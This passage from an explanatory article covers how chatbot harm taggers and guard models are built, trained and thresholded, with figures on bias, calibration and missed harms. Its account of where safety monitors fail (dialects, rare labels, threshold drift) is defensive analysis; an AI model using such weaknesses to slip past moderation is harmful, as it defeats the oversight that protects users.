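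Markov and colleagues found that separate heads reduced interference between categories and had fewer parameters to train than one larger network with eight outputs. Interference can arise when labels share intermediate numbers. For example, a change that improves the detection of sexual content might alter a number that the self-harm score also depends on. Separate heads prevent this within the heads, but all eight still share the transformer. Markov and colleagues don't quantify the benefit.

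This design takes little compute because a lightweight model processes the text once and the heads add little to that. It also produces eight separate scores, each of which can have its own threshold.

### Iris's pruned model

Iris is much larger, and Reflection did more to reduce the computation needed to run it. Ovalle and colleagues started with the company's own 32-layer language model. The first three layers are ordinary transformer layers. The other 29 each contain 256 small networks called experts, and the model uses eight of them for each token. This design lets a model have many parameters while using only a few of them at a time.

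The researchers first asked how many layers a tagger needs. They froze the model and trained a simple classifier on each layer's hidden vectors to predict whether a text was harmful. They scored each classifier from 0 to 1 on how well it detected harm at false-positive rates of up to 10%.

| Hidden vectors from | Requests | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 18 | 0.770 | 0.619 |
| Layer 32 (the last) | 0.696 | 0.512 |

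The later layers made harm harder to detect, perhaps because they specialise in choosing the next word. Reflection therefore kept the first 18 layers and discarded the other 14. The test used only 514 requests and 552 responses, so it can't identify the best layer precisely. But performance had levelled off by about layer 16, so the exact choice probably matters little.

Next, the researchers removed half the experts. They ran 34,100 examples through the model, counted how often it selected each expert, and kept the 128 selected most often in each layer. These accounted for 78% of the selections on average. The resulting model has 28.7 billion parameters but uses 3.2 billion for each token.

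Iris has two heads, one for requests and one for responses, and each produces 14 scores. The request head uses the hidden vector at the last token of the request. That vector can't contain anything from the response, so the request's scores don't depend on what the chatbot writes. The response head uses the hidden vector at the last token of the response, which can also reflect the request and any earlier conversation. This head can therefore learn to score the answer in the earlier example differently when it is about pills than when it is about flour, even though the wording is the same.

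Each of the 14 labels has its own weights, which act directly on the hidden vector rather than on intermediate numbers as in OpenAI's heads. One head can therefore serve all 14 labels without the kind of interference that OpenAI wanted to avoid. Reflection trained the heads and the remaining layers together using binary cross-entropy, and left out any label that the jury hadn't recorded.

Processing a token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter, so a 1,500-token conversation needs about 2 × 3.2 billion × 1,500, or 9.6 trillion operations. Iris uses only a ninth of its 28.7 billion parameters at a time, but all of them have to be held in memory, and it needs a data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes. The model produces 28 scores, 14 for the request and 14 for the response, without generating any text.

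### Guard models that write their verdicts

Other guard models can still generate text, and they write out their answers. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes one that Meta built from a 7-billion-parameter language model. The model's input contains instructions, a numbered list of harm categories and the conversation. It writes "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" it lists the codes of the categories the text violates. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. Llama Guard should label the request safe and the response unsafe, with the code for criminal planning.

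Llama Guard produces only one score, which measures overall harm. Before a language model writes a token, it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the probability of "unsafe" as the first token serves as the score. The model then lists category codes, but without scores that an operator can compare with separate thresholds. To get a score for each category, Inan and colleagues ran the model once per category, with only that category in the instructions. A 14-label taxonomy would require 14 runs.

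The list format allows several categories, but each text in the training data seems to have had only one. The data contained 13,997 pairs of requests and responses, and the published counts for the six harm categories and the safe class add up to 13,997 for requests and again for responses. The definition of criminal planning also limited it to texts that fitted no other category. A model trained on this data may well name the main harm in a response and leave out the second.

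*Qwen3Guard*, from the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen team, works in a similar way. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes an output of up to three lines: a verdict of safe, controversial or unsafe; a list of categories; and, for responses, whether the chatbot refused. Strict operators can treat controversial texts as unsafe, and lenient ones can let them through, but this choice is much coarser than a threshold set anywhere between 0 and 1.

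Some newer models write out their reasoning before they give a verdict. Ovalle and colleagues compared the average computation several models needed per request or response, assuming that each model processes its instructions once and reuses the result. Shieldstral and GPT-OSS-Safeguard are guard models, and Qwen3.8-27B is a general-purpose language model.

| Model | Tokens written | Trillions of operations |
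|---|---|---|
| Iris | 0 | 9.8 |
| Shieldstral-1.0-3B | 1 | 19.9 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 12 | 27.4 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, high effort | 1,758 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, highest effort | 766 | 140.3 |

The compute a model needs depends on how many parameters it uses per token as well as how many tokens it writes. Qwen3Guard writes 12 tokens but uses all of its roughly 8 billion parameters for each one, while GPT-OSS-Safeguard uses 3.6 billion per token. The table understates the delay for models that write a lot, because a model can process many input tokens at once but has to write its answer one token at a time.

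The scores from reasoning models are also hard to use. Ovalle and colleagues found that they cluster near 0 or 1, probably because a model that has reasoned its way to a conclusion is almost certain to output it. When safe and harmful texts both score 0.99, no threshold can separate them, so an operator can only reduce false alarms by missing many harmful texts. Lowering the reasoning effort doesn't reliably help. When each model could flag at most 5% of safe texts, it helped Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash catch more harm but made GLM-5.3-Flash worse.

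Written verdicts are flexible because an operator can change the categories by editing the instructions, but they are poorly suited to streaming. When Zhao and colleagues used Qwen3Guard to check a response every 32 tokens, they had it start again from the beginning each time. By the end of a 320-token response, it would have processed 1,760 response tokens.

They therefore built a second version, Stream Qwen3Guard, which processes each token once and has separate heads for requests and responses, as Iris does. It gives a verdict after every token of the response, and flags the response when two tokens in a row look unsafe or controversial. It is slightly less accurate than the version that writes its verdicts. Its category scores also come from softmax, so raising one lowers the others. If a response gives out someone's home address and explains how to attack them there, the privacy and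 violence scores can't both be high.

### Reading the chatbot's own activations

All the models so far process the text separately from the chatbot. But the chatbot has already computed hidden vectors, called activations, for every token it processed or wrote. A small classifier, called a probe, can use these activations instead of processing the text again.

Scoring several harms with a probe adds very few weights to the model. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) studied two kinds of probe on models with up to 72 billion parameters. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the simpler probe needs 3,584 weights, one for each entry in the last token's hidden vector at a single layer. The larger probe uses every layer and scores every token, and has 100,352 weights. At 3,584 weights per label, a simple probe for 14 labels would need about 50,000.

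Labels are the larger expense, because each new chatbot needs its own probe. Wu and Wei measured a probe's error as the chance that it ranks a random pair of examples, one from each class, in the wrong order. Guessing gives an error of 0.5. For larger probes that distinguish true statements from false ones, they found that the error roughly follows

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B / (B + D√N)

Here N is the size of the chatbot in billions of parameters, D is the number of labelled examples, and B is a constant, about 3,400 for the Qwen2.5 family. E(N) is the lowest error the probe can reach with any number of labels, which is 0.15 × N^(−0.22) for the same family. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the formula predicts an error of about 0.32 with 1,000 labels, 0.14 with 10,000 and 0.10 with 100,000. Adding labels beyond 100,000 would hardly reduce the error, but using a larger chatbot would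 reduce it further.

The same pattern held for harmful requests, with different constants. Those tests are weaker evidence about responses, because the labels in the general-harm, jailbreak and prompt-injection tasks all depend on whether the request is harmful. A probe for responses also has to distinguish refusals from harm. That may be feasible, since *LLM Safety From Within* (2026) cites research that found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal in a model's activations.

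Probes produce continuous scores, so thresholds work normally. How well probes handle many labels at once remains unproven. The probes in *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reached F1 scores of 83% to 99% on three safety benchmarks, but they only separated harmful text from safe text. They also used only the chatbot's final layer, and Reflection's tests suggest that an earlier layer might have worked better, at least in some models.

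Only operators with access to the chatbot's activations can use a probe, which rules out most companies that rent a chatbot over the internet. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) warns that activations may encode sensitive information from the conversation, so an operator who saves them for retraining should restrict access and delete them after a limited time.

The same paper notes that probes inherit the biases and gaps of the model they are attached to. If a chatbot doesn't recognise a new slur, it may repeat the slur, and its probe may fail to flag the response. A separate tagger has gaps too, but they are less likely to match the chatbot's.

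## How is a tagger trained when labels are missing, rare or lopsided?

Binary cross-entropy compares each score with a recorded yes or no, so a tagger can only be as good as those records. Annotators often leave out labels that apply. Some harms are so rare that a dataset barely contains them, and some harmless words appear mostly in harmful examples. More data of the same kind won't fix these problems, so developers change how the model learns from the data or add examples chosen to correct them.

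### When a blank isn't a "no"

Suppose a chatbot writes a phishing email. The response is both fraud and illegal activity, but the annotator records only fraud. The tagger correctly gives illegal activity a score of 0.9. The effect of this example on training depends on how the developer treats the missing label.

| Record for illegal activity | Target | Loss | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator recorded "yes" | 1 | 0.11 | −0.10 |
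| Blank, counted as "no" | 0 | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| Blank, masked | none | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a tagger correctly gives a label a score of 0.9 for a response, but the label was left blank in the training data. Treating the blank as "no" gives a loss of −ln(1 − 0.9), or about 2.3, and training then pushes the correct score down sharply. Masking leaves the label out of the loss for that response, so the blank doesn't push the score up or down.

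The same problem arises when an operator adds a new label to an old dataset. For example, an operator with 50,000 old responses might add a label for coercive control, and annotators might find 300 cases in a fresh batch. If 1% of the old responses also contain coercive control, there are another 500 unmarked cases in the old data. Counting blanks as "no" then gives the model 300 examples marked "yes" and 500 similar ones marked "no". If the model can't tell these 800 apart, binary cross-entropy is lowest when it gives each a score equal to the share marked "yes", which is 300 ÷ 800, or about 0.38. A filter with a threshold of 0.50 would miss them all.

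Masking the old blanks avoids this. The developer has to mask them even on responses that annotators marked completely safe, because the annotators were using the old taxonomy. The tagger then learns the new label only from the fresh batch.

Masking every blank fails if the data contains only "yes" records, because a model that scores 1 for everything then has zero loss. In that case, the developer has to find some answers that are reliably "no" or fill in the blanks.

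### Filling the blanks with guesses

Kou, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried the second option in *Rethinking Toxicity Evaluation in Large Language Model*. They built three datasets with 14 harm categories plus "none of the above". Two of the datasets contain requests, and the third, R-A-MLL, contains chatbot responses. Each training example is labeled only with the category an annotator found most salient. For the validation and test items, ten annotators independently chose every category that applied, and a majority vote decided the final labels.

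Kou and colleagues count 24,034 labels on 15,063 of these fully labelled items, about 1.6 per item, although their table of splits lists only 10,000 such items. If the training data has a similar number of labels per text, keeping only one discards more than a third of the labels.

Their method replaces the blanks with pseudo-labels, which are a model's guesses:

1. A classifier gives every training text a provisional score for each category.
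2. The method adjusts the scores so that texts with similar meanings have similar scores. If the phishing email's closest neighbours score high for illegal activity, its own score should rise too.
3. The scores become yes or no. The method measures how common each category is in the validation set, then marks the same share of training texts "yes", starting from the highest score. If fraud applied to 8% of validation responses, the top 8% of the 29,994 training responses, or 2,399, would count as fraud.
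4. The final tagger trains on these pseudo-labels with binary cross-entropy. A small network also blends the weights of categories that often occur together in the validation set, so learning about one helps with the other.

The gains were uneven on the response dataset. The table shows mean average precision, the area under the precision-recall curve averaged over all categories. The rival is whichever of the 11 other training methods did best with the same base model.

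| Base model | Pseudo-labels | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.306 | 0.298 |
| GPT-2 | 0.271 | 0.276 |
| DeepSeek | 0.250 | 0.162 |

Kou and colleagues write that their method consistently has the best average precision, but a rival narrowly beat it with GPT-2. Their method was better at ordering the categories within a response. With RoBERTa, it ranked a category that didn't apply above one that did in 8.7% of such pairs, compared with 14.1% for the best rival.

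They also added the steps one at a time with RoBERTa. Average precision on responses rose from 0.280 to 0.287 with the neighbour adjustment, then to 0.291 with the pseudo-labels and 0.306 with the blended weights. They used a single random seed, so a difference as small as 0.004 may be luck. Their tagger also scored higher than GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model (0.31 versus 0.27). The comparison is a little unfair to GPT-4o, because they reduced its answers to yes or no, and average precision favours graded scores.

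The paper includes a theorem that pseudo-labels lead to no more error than counting blanks as "no". It rests on the assumption that the pseudo-labels are at least as reliable as those automatic "no"s. Kou and colleagues define unreliability, ξ, as the highest chance that a training label is wrong for any text and category. They then borrow an earlier result in which the number of examples needed to guarantee a given error rate is roughly proportional to

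1 / ln(2 / (1 + ξ))

The guarantee requires less data when the pseudo-labels are more reliable. Reducing ξ from 0.4 to 0.2, for example, cuts the amount required by about 30%. But a better guarantee doesn't prove that the actual error will be lower.

The assumption can also fail. Pseudo-labels can add false labels, an error that counting blanks as "no" cannot cause because it can only miss labels. If fraud made up 8% of the validation set but only 4% of the training data, step 3 would still mark 8% of the training texts as fraud, and at least half of those marks would be wrong. An operator using this method therefore needs a fully labelled sample that resembles the training data.

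### Iris's far zeros and teacher scores

Reflection took a more cautious approach and looked for reliable "no"s. If the jury of language models judged a record safe, Ovalle and colleagues set all 14 labels to "no". If the jury judged it harmful, they set the labels the jury named to "yes" and at most one other label to "no". They call this single "no" a "far zero" because records must rarely violate both its category and that of the recorded harm. They masked the remaining labels.

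The phishing email would be marked "yes" for fraud, and biological weapons might be its far zero. Training would ignore the other 12 labels, including illegal activity. No label gets more far zeros than "yes" examples, so the tagger doesn't learn to score a rare label low on every response.

Without far zeros, every negative label would come from a safe record, and the model could score all 14 labels high on anything harmful without penalty. Far zeros prevent this, but they only help the model learn easy distinctions. Iris cannot learn from any jury-labelled record that a response is fraud but not illegal activity, because the rule always masks such close neighbours.

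The effect on accuracy looks small. With false alarms limited to 5% of safe responses, Ovalle and colleagues found that Iris's catch rate fell from 93.2% to 91.5% when the correct label had to pass the threshold. For illegal activity, it fell from 90.0% to 85.0%. But each test item has only one recorded category, so the test can't show whether Iris finds a second harm in a response, which is the main reason for masking.

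Iris also learned from 106,978 records that the jury never labelled. A larger, 52-layer model, called the teacher, scored them. Ovalle and colleagues trained the teacher three times on 46,839 labelled records, using different random seeds, and averaged the three sets of scores. Iris then learned to match the averages. If a response averages 0.9 for fraud and 0.6 for illegal activity, those numbers become Iris's targets, and training stops raising the second score once it reaches 0.6.

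Teacher scores retain the model's uncertainty, unlike yes-or-no pseudo-labels, and they leave no labels missing. However, the teacher was trained on labelled records of the same kind, so any consistent mistake in those records can spread to more than 100,000 new ones.

### Making a few examples go further

Markov and colleagues found self-harm in 0.04% of the user requests that OpenAI sampled for its 2022 tagger, and hateful threats in 0.017%. A random sample of 100,000 requests would therefore contain about 40 examples of self-harm and 17 of hateful threats.

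A model can have a low average loss without learning a rare label. About 0.3% of the comments in the Jigsaw dataset are threats, so a model that gave every comment a threat score of 0.003 would have an average loss of only about 0.02, but it would never flag anything.

Class weighting is the standard remedy. It multiplies the loss on every "yes" example by a weight, w. Setting w to 323 would give Jigsaw's threats as much total influence as all the other comments combined. The drawback is that it inflates the scores. If a share p of a group of similar texts truly has the label, the weighted loss is lowest at

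s = wp / (wp + 1 − p)

With w = 323 and p = 1%, the score is 0.77. A filter with a threshold of 0.50 would flag the whole group, although 99% of it is harmless. With this weight, a comment that an annotator wrongly marked as a threat would also count 323 times.

The alternative is to lower the threshold without changing the scores. opus-research's *Opus Moderation 2*, a small open tagger, uses no class weights. It is trained to predict the share of annotators who chose each label, which never exceeds 0.535 for severe toxicity. The developer therefore suggests a threshold of 0.2 for that label and 0.5 for most others, and admits that the label is still weak. Neither weights nor thresholds give the model new information about what severe toxicity looks like.

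### Writing new examples

When a label has few examples, a language model can write more. OpenAI had almost no self-harm texts when it began work on its tagger, so Markov and colleagues had GPT-3 write some, using prompts made by filling a template with random details. In one prompt, they requested an online forum post in which a young teenage girl describes how a friend cut themselves last week. The post had to include the word "camera", contain some errors and avoid the phrase "self-harm". The random details made the texts more varied, and banning the phrase kept the tagger from learning to rely on it.

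For labels that were still rare after several rounds of collection, the researchers prompted a language model with real harmful examples and asked for more like them. They sent the generated examples to annotators and also read through them to check for amplified biases. They report a noticeable improvement but give no figure.

The researchers then tried a cheaper method that skipped the annotators. They generated twice as many examples as their labelled dataset contained, and counted an example as harmful if its prompt had asked for harmful text. Adding this data made the model worse.

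Markov and colleagues suspect that wrong labels worsened a model that already had plenty of correct ones. For example, a prompt for a post about self-harm may produce a story about recovery, which the taxonomy treats as harmless. Earlier studies had found that generated data helps, but most of them started with only a handful of labels, when even noisy examples are better than none.

The experiment changed both the amount of synthetic data and the way it was labelled, so it can't show which change caused the damage. Today's models also follow instructions much better than GPT-3 did, which should reduce the noise. Reflection still had the jury also judge the synthetic examples among Iris's labelled records, rather than trusting the labels implied by the prompts. The same caution applies when operators generate examples after a live failure.

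### Why "black women." scored as hate

Early versions of OpenAI's tagger were highly confident that the text "black women." was hateful. The phrase is neutral, but internet text that mentions some groups often attacks them, so a model can reduce its loss by treating a group's name as evidence of hate.

Markov and colleagues traced a similar error to the training data. Their tagger could score "all immigrants." as hate. Of the 21 training examples that contained that phrase, 17 were hateful and four were safe. A model that used only the phrase would minimize its loss by scoring it 17 ÷ 21, or 0.81.

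To find more of these shortcuts, they took training examples that the model flagged and removed words one at a time until the score fell below 0.8. The average example shrank from 722 characters to 16. About 97% of the remaining fragments were harmful, judging by other companies' taggers and lists of keywords. The rest included full stops and other irrelevant symbols. Separately, testers found that "I hate black cats!" scored high for hate and violence, and that a "#" raised the hate score, probably because many of the hateful examples were tweets.

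To correct this, the researchers added contrast pairs built from templates such as "[subject] is selfish". The sentence counted as hateful if the subject was a group of people and safe if it was an object, such as a black blanket. Both "black" and "selfish" now appeared in safe sentences, so the model had to learn the combination of words instead of predicting hate from either one alone.

The next table shows the area under the precision-recall curve on OpenAI's production traffic, without separate figures for requests and responses. The model in the first column was trained on about 90,000 public examples, and each later column adds data to the previous column's training set.

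| Label | Public data | Plus 69,000 synthetic examples | Plus 60,000 production examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Threatening hate | 0.393 | 0.570 | 0.851 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |
| Graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |

The templated synthetic examples improved detection of hate the most, as intended, but detection of graphic violence got worse. Adding real examples from production then improved detection for every label, and the gain on hate was about twice as large as the gain from the templated examples. Templated examples are useful for correcting a known shortcut but are a poor substitute for labelled traffic.

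They didn't remove the bias either. Markov and colleagues say the word "gay" could still raise the hate score, and "her" could still raise the sexual score.

opus-research used the same idea to reduce false flags on refusals. The developer wrote safe examples full of alarming words and marked every label "no". False flags on new phrasings fell from 12.5% to zero, while the share of abusive texts caught stayed at 75%, or about six out of eight. These were tiny tests.

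The same tagger's developer also added more examples of jailbreaks, which are requests designed to trick a chatbot into breaking its rules, but without matching safe requests. The developer reported that the tagger caught 99% of the jailbreaks. In a later test, it wrongly flagged 49.5% of 400 long but legitimate requests, probably because it had learned to associate length with jailbreaks.

### Which groups still get false flags?

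Researchers have audited several newer guard models for this kind of bias. These audits used social media posts, web sentences, requests or short test sentences rather than chatbot responses, so they provide only indirect evidence about response filters.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) reports how often each of three guard models flagged web sentences that mention people of different genders.

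| Sentences mentioning | Llama Guard 3 | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender people | 21.5% | 33.0% | 43.6% |
| Transgender people | 38.1% | 48.1% | 68.3% |
| Men | 19.4% | 31.3% | 42.1% |
| Women | 30.1% | 43.3% | 56.5% |

The rates are high partly because every sentence had already triggered at least one filter of the kind developers use to clean training data. The gaps between groups are more informative, but they aren't due only to bias. For example, web pages that mention women or transgender people may include more pornography, which a guard model should flag.

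Two annotators read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 91.3% of the text that the guard models flagged. That suggests many false flags, but Stranisci and colleagues deliberately picked many sentences on which the systems disagreed. They also asked the annotators whether to remove each text from a training set, which isn't quite the same as asking whether it is harmful.

Purpose-written test sentences avoid the problem of differing content. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, used a public collection of them in 11 languages. It includes harmless sentences that resemble hate, such as neutral mentions of a group or replies that quote an insult to condemn it, and hateful sentences with no slurs or swearing. The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard, another multilingual guard model.

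| Language | Qwen3Guard: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

Both models had their lowest rate of false flags in Hindi, but they missed far more hate in Hindi than in English. Anyone who checked only the false flags would think Hindi was the best-served language. Sabadin and colleagues argue that auditors should always report both kinds of error, and the results in this table support their argument.

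The sentences are deliberately difficult, so the rates don't predict how often these models would flag ordinary traffic. The researchers also presented each sentence as a user's request to a chatbot, although neither model was built to moderate hate speech in general. Two of the three authors work for a company that builds safety systems.

Reclaimed slurs are especially hard to tag because the same word can be an attack or a sign of belonging. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested OpenAI's moderation model, Llama Guard 3 and six other models on 300 social media posts. Each post contained one of three slurs, and at least five members of the relevant community had judged how the writer used it. No model reliably agreed with them, and all did worst on language reclaimed in Black communities.

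Chance and Chang also tried adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt, which changed the models' stated reasons more than their verdicts. For some guard models, the researchers had to count any flag as a verdict that the slur was derogatory, although the model may have flagged something else in the post. Still, an operator probably can't fix this problem just by rewriting the policy. OpenAI's templates wouldn't fix it either, since they train a model to treat a group plus an insult as hate. The model would need pairs of examples that use the same slur in both senses, with enough context to tell them apart.

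### Dialect

A tagger can penalise a way of speaking even when the text mentions no group. *How AI Fails* (2025) compares the average scores that toxic-bert, an open tagger with the same six labels as the Jigsaw dataset, gave to texts in African American English and in standard American English. The toxicity score was 0.28 for the African American English texts and 0.15 for the others. For identity hate the scores were 0.046 and 0.005, a ninefold difference, while for threats they were almost equal. Checking only the toxicity label would have missed the largest relative gap. The two sets of texts weren't translations of each other, so some of the difference may come from their subject matter.

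To control for content, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, had a language model rewrite requests for an image generator in five dialects, then ran each version through several filters. One small open classifier wrongly flagged 15.6% of the safe requests in standard American English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English, but only 8.0% in Jamaican English. Random typos that changed the text by a similar amount barely affected the rate, so the classifier was reacting to the dialect and not just to unfamiliar spelling.

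OpenAI's moderation service wrongly flagged only about 0.2% of safe requests in any dialect. But it caught 30.0% of harmful requests in standard English, compared with 26.9% in African American English and 25.4% in Jamaican English, so speakers of those two dialects would get slightly less protection from it.

Labels can introduce bias before training starts. Sabadin and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Sap and colleagues in which annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive after learning its probable dialect. An operator could give annotators the same information. Replacing the annotators with language models is unlikely to help. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), 18 of 19 models rated speakers of African American English as more toxic. The average difference was a modest 0.091, but nearly all the models erred in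 the same direction, so combining their ratings wouldn't cancel it out.

If the labels are sound, a more balanced training set may be enough. Kim and colleagues retrained the small classifier on different mixtures of dialects while keeping the number of examples fixed. When all the training data was in standard English, the false-positive rate for the other dialects differed from the standard rate by 11.5 percentage points on average. With equal shares of all six varieties, the gap disappeared. Training data with only 1% dialect examples reduced it to about 0.1 points.

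With only 0.5%, the gap was 5.2 points. It fell to 3.0 when the model was shown those few examples more often, but results varied so much between training runs that the improvement could be chance. The same language model wrote the dialect examples for both training and testing, and the retrained classifier got nearly everything right, which suggests the test was easy. Real speakers vary far more, so an operator should expect to need more than 1% and should have native speakers write or check the examples.

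## Where should thresholds be set, and how is accuracy measured?

The operator of even a well-trained tagger must choose the score at which the filter acts. This choice is hardest for rare harms, because false alarms can far outnumber real cases even when the false-positive rate is low.

### Why most flags for a rare harm are wrong

Suppose 0.03% of responses truly have the self-harm label, which is close to the 0.04% that OpenAI found among user requests in 2022. A filter with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would do this with a million responses:

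| | Responses | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Truly self-harm | 300 | 270 |
| Not self-harm | 999,700 | 9,997 |

Its precision is 270 ÷ 10,267, or about 2.6%. Reviewers would read 38 flagged responses for every real case, and at 30 seconds each, reading all 10,267 would take about 86 hours.

With prevalence π, recall r and false-positive rate f, the general formula is

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

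Better recall would barely improve precision, which would reach only 2.9% even if the tagger caught all 300 cases. To reach 50% precision, the operator would have to cut the false-positive rate to 0.027%, or about one false flag per 3,700 safe responses.

Few test sets are large enough to confirm such a low rate. If a filter flags none of n safe responses, we can be 95% confident that its true false-positive rate is below 3/n. Confirming a rate of 0.027% therefore takes about 11,000 safe responses, with none of them flagged. The test set that Ovalle and colleagues built for Iris, which is large for the field, has 3,298.

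Low precision is sometimes acceptable. Showing a helpline to 10,000 people who don't need it does little damage, but blocking 10,000 harmless answers would annoy many users.

### How the labels add up

The more labels a filter has, the more likely it is to wrongly flag a safe response. If each of 14 labels wrongly flags 1% of safe responses, and the errors are independent, about 13% of safe responses get at least one false flag (1 − 0.99¹⁴). To keep that total at 5%, each label could wrongly flag only about 0.37% of safe responses (1 − 0.95^(1/14)).

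Real errors are rarely independent. An essay on the history of nerve gas might trigger the labels for chemical weapons, violence and illegal activity all at once, and it is still only one wrongly flagged response. The total false-positive rate equals the sum of the labels' rates divided by the average number of labels on each wrongly flagged response. For 14 labels at 1% each, this gives:

| Overlap between the false flags | Safe responses flagged |
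|---|---|
| Every label flags the same responses | 1% |
| Two labels per wrongly flagged response, on average | 7% |
| Independent errors | 13% |
| No two labels flag the same response | 14% |

Independence is therefore close to the worst case. An operator who allows each label a false-positive rate of 0.37% will probably end up well under 5% in total and miss harm unnecessarily. A better method is to measure the total rate on a sample of safe responses and relax the thresholds until it reaches 5%.

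The risk of a false positive adds up in the same way when a filter splits a long text into windows and blocks it if any window is flagged. If each window has a 1% false-positive rate and errors are independent, a harmless 85-window document has a 57% chance of being blocked. opus-research warns that its tagger, which produces many false flags on long requests, would block such a document essentially every time. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 reduced those false flags only from 49.5% to 42.8%.

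Streaming filters have this problem too, because they check each response many times. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) tested ResponseGuard, a guard model that gives one overall harm score and rechecks the response after every sentence. It stopped 95.0% of harmful responses before they finished, typically 7% of the way through. It also interrupted 28.5% of harmless ones, which few chatbot operators would accept.

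### Setting a threshold for each label

One way to set a threshold is to compare the costs of the two kinds of mistake. Let M be the cost of missing a harmful response and A the cost of a false alarm. If the score s is the true probability of harm, flagging is worthwhile when sM is greater than (1 − s)A, so the threshold should be

t = A / (A + M)

If missing a self-harm response is 99 times as bad as showing an unnecessary helpline, the threshold should be 0.01. For profanity, the threshold should be 0.8 if blocking a harmless joke is four times as bad as letting a swear word through. These ratios are guesses, but setting thresholds this way requires the operator to state how much each mistake matters.

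The other way to set a threshold is to start from how many responses reviewers can read. If they can read 500 a day, the filter sends them the 500 with the highest scores, and the threshold is the score of the 500th. A team that covers several labels should give each free review slot to the label whose next response is most likely to contain serious harm, rather than split its time equally.

A single threshold for all labels catches some harms more often than others. Ovalle and colleagues applied one cutoff to the highest of Iris's 14 scores and allowed it to flag 5% of safe requests. It caught 88.3% of the requests about coercive control but 61.1% of those about chemical weapons. With a separate threshold for each label, an operator more worried about chemical weapons could lower that threshold and raise another to stay within the 5% limit. The counts for each label are small, though. Iris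 caught every fraud response under the equivalent limit for responses, but there were only 75 of them, so its true miss rate could be as high as 4%.

Thresholds also need correcting after failures. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that harmful content had slipped through and said it was tuning its thresholds. Lowering a threshold works if the missed responses scored just below it. If they scored close to zero, a threshold low enough to catch them would also flag a lot of harmless text, so the tagger needs retraining.

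### Can the scores be trusted as probabilities?

The cost formula only works if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the responses that score 0.8 are truly harmful. A common measure is expected calibration error. It sorts predictions into bins by the model's confidence in its verdict, then averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

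Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and N is the total. Suppose a guard model assigns 90% confidence to its predictions on 60 responses and classifies 51 of them (85%) correctly. It assigns 70% confidence to its predictions on another 40 and classifies 30 (75%) correctly. Its calibration error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 5%.

ResponseGuard's calibration error was 4.3%. Na reduced it to 1.5% with temperature scaling, which divides every raw score by the same constant before the sigmoid. A raw score of 4 normally becomes 0.98, but with a temperature of 2 it becomes 0.88. This brings the scores closer to the actual probability that a response is harmful. It doesn't change the order of the responses, so it can't help a filter catch more harm at a given false-positive rate.

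A tagger's confidence is useful for deciding which cases to send to human reviewers. When ResponseGuard abstained on the half of cases it was least confident about, its error rate fell from 17.2% to 5.5% on the rest. The test cases included images as well as text.

Calibration error can be misleading for rare labels. In the example above, a tagger that gave every response a self-harm score of 0.0003 would be almost perfectly calibrated, but it would be useless because its scores couldn't distinguish self-harm responses from the rest.

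Calibration also depends on how common harmful responses are. Suppose that on a test set that is half harmful, a score of 0.9 correctly means a 90% chance of harm, or odds of 9 to 1. In traffic where only 0.03% of responses are harmful, those odds shrink by a factor of more than 3,000. If the harmful and safe texts are otherwise similar to those in the test set, the same score now means a probability of about 0.3%.

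A threshold chosen to give a certain false-positive rate on one dataset may not give the same rate on another. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) describes several monitors with thresholds chosen to flag 1% of harmless opening requests from one public chat log. On another log, the same thresholds flagged 2.0% to 3.6%.

*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), which tests guardrails based on text similarity, found a much larger shift with replies from AI agents. A threshold that raised no false alarms on 192 calibration replies from each of two models later flagged 7.8% of one model's harmless replies and 35.9% of the other's. The researchers had changed both the request templates and the format of the source material, so they can't say which caused the shift. For the first model, the stricter threshold also reduced correct detections from 11 of 19 to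 1.

A new version of the tagger can shift the scores even if the traffic stays the same. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading its moderation model and warns developers that they may need to recalibrate rules based on its category scores.

### What an average can hide

Researchers combine the results for separate labels in two common ways. A macro average gives every label equal weight. A micro average adds up the correct flags, false alarms and misses for all labels first, so common labels dominate. With invented counts:

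| Label | Correct flags | False alarms | Misses | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 900 | 100 | 100 | 90% |
| Threat | 2 | 8 | 8 | 20% |
| Macro average | | | | 55% |
| Micro average | 902 | 108 | 108 | 89% |

The tagger's failure on threats barely lowers the micro average. The failure is visible in the macro average, but that average can swing widely when a rare label has only ten examples. Operators should look at the figures for each label before either average.

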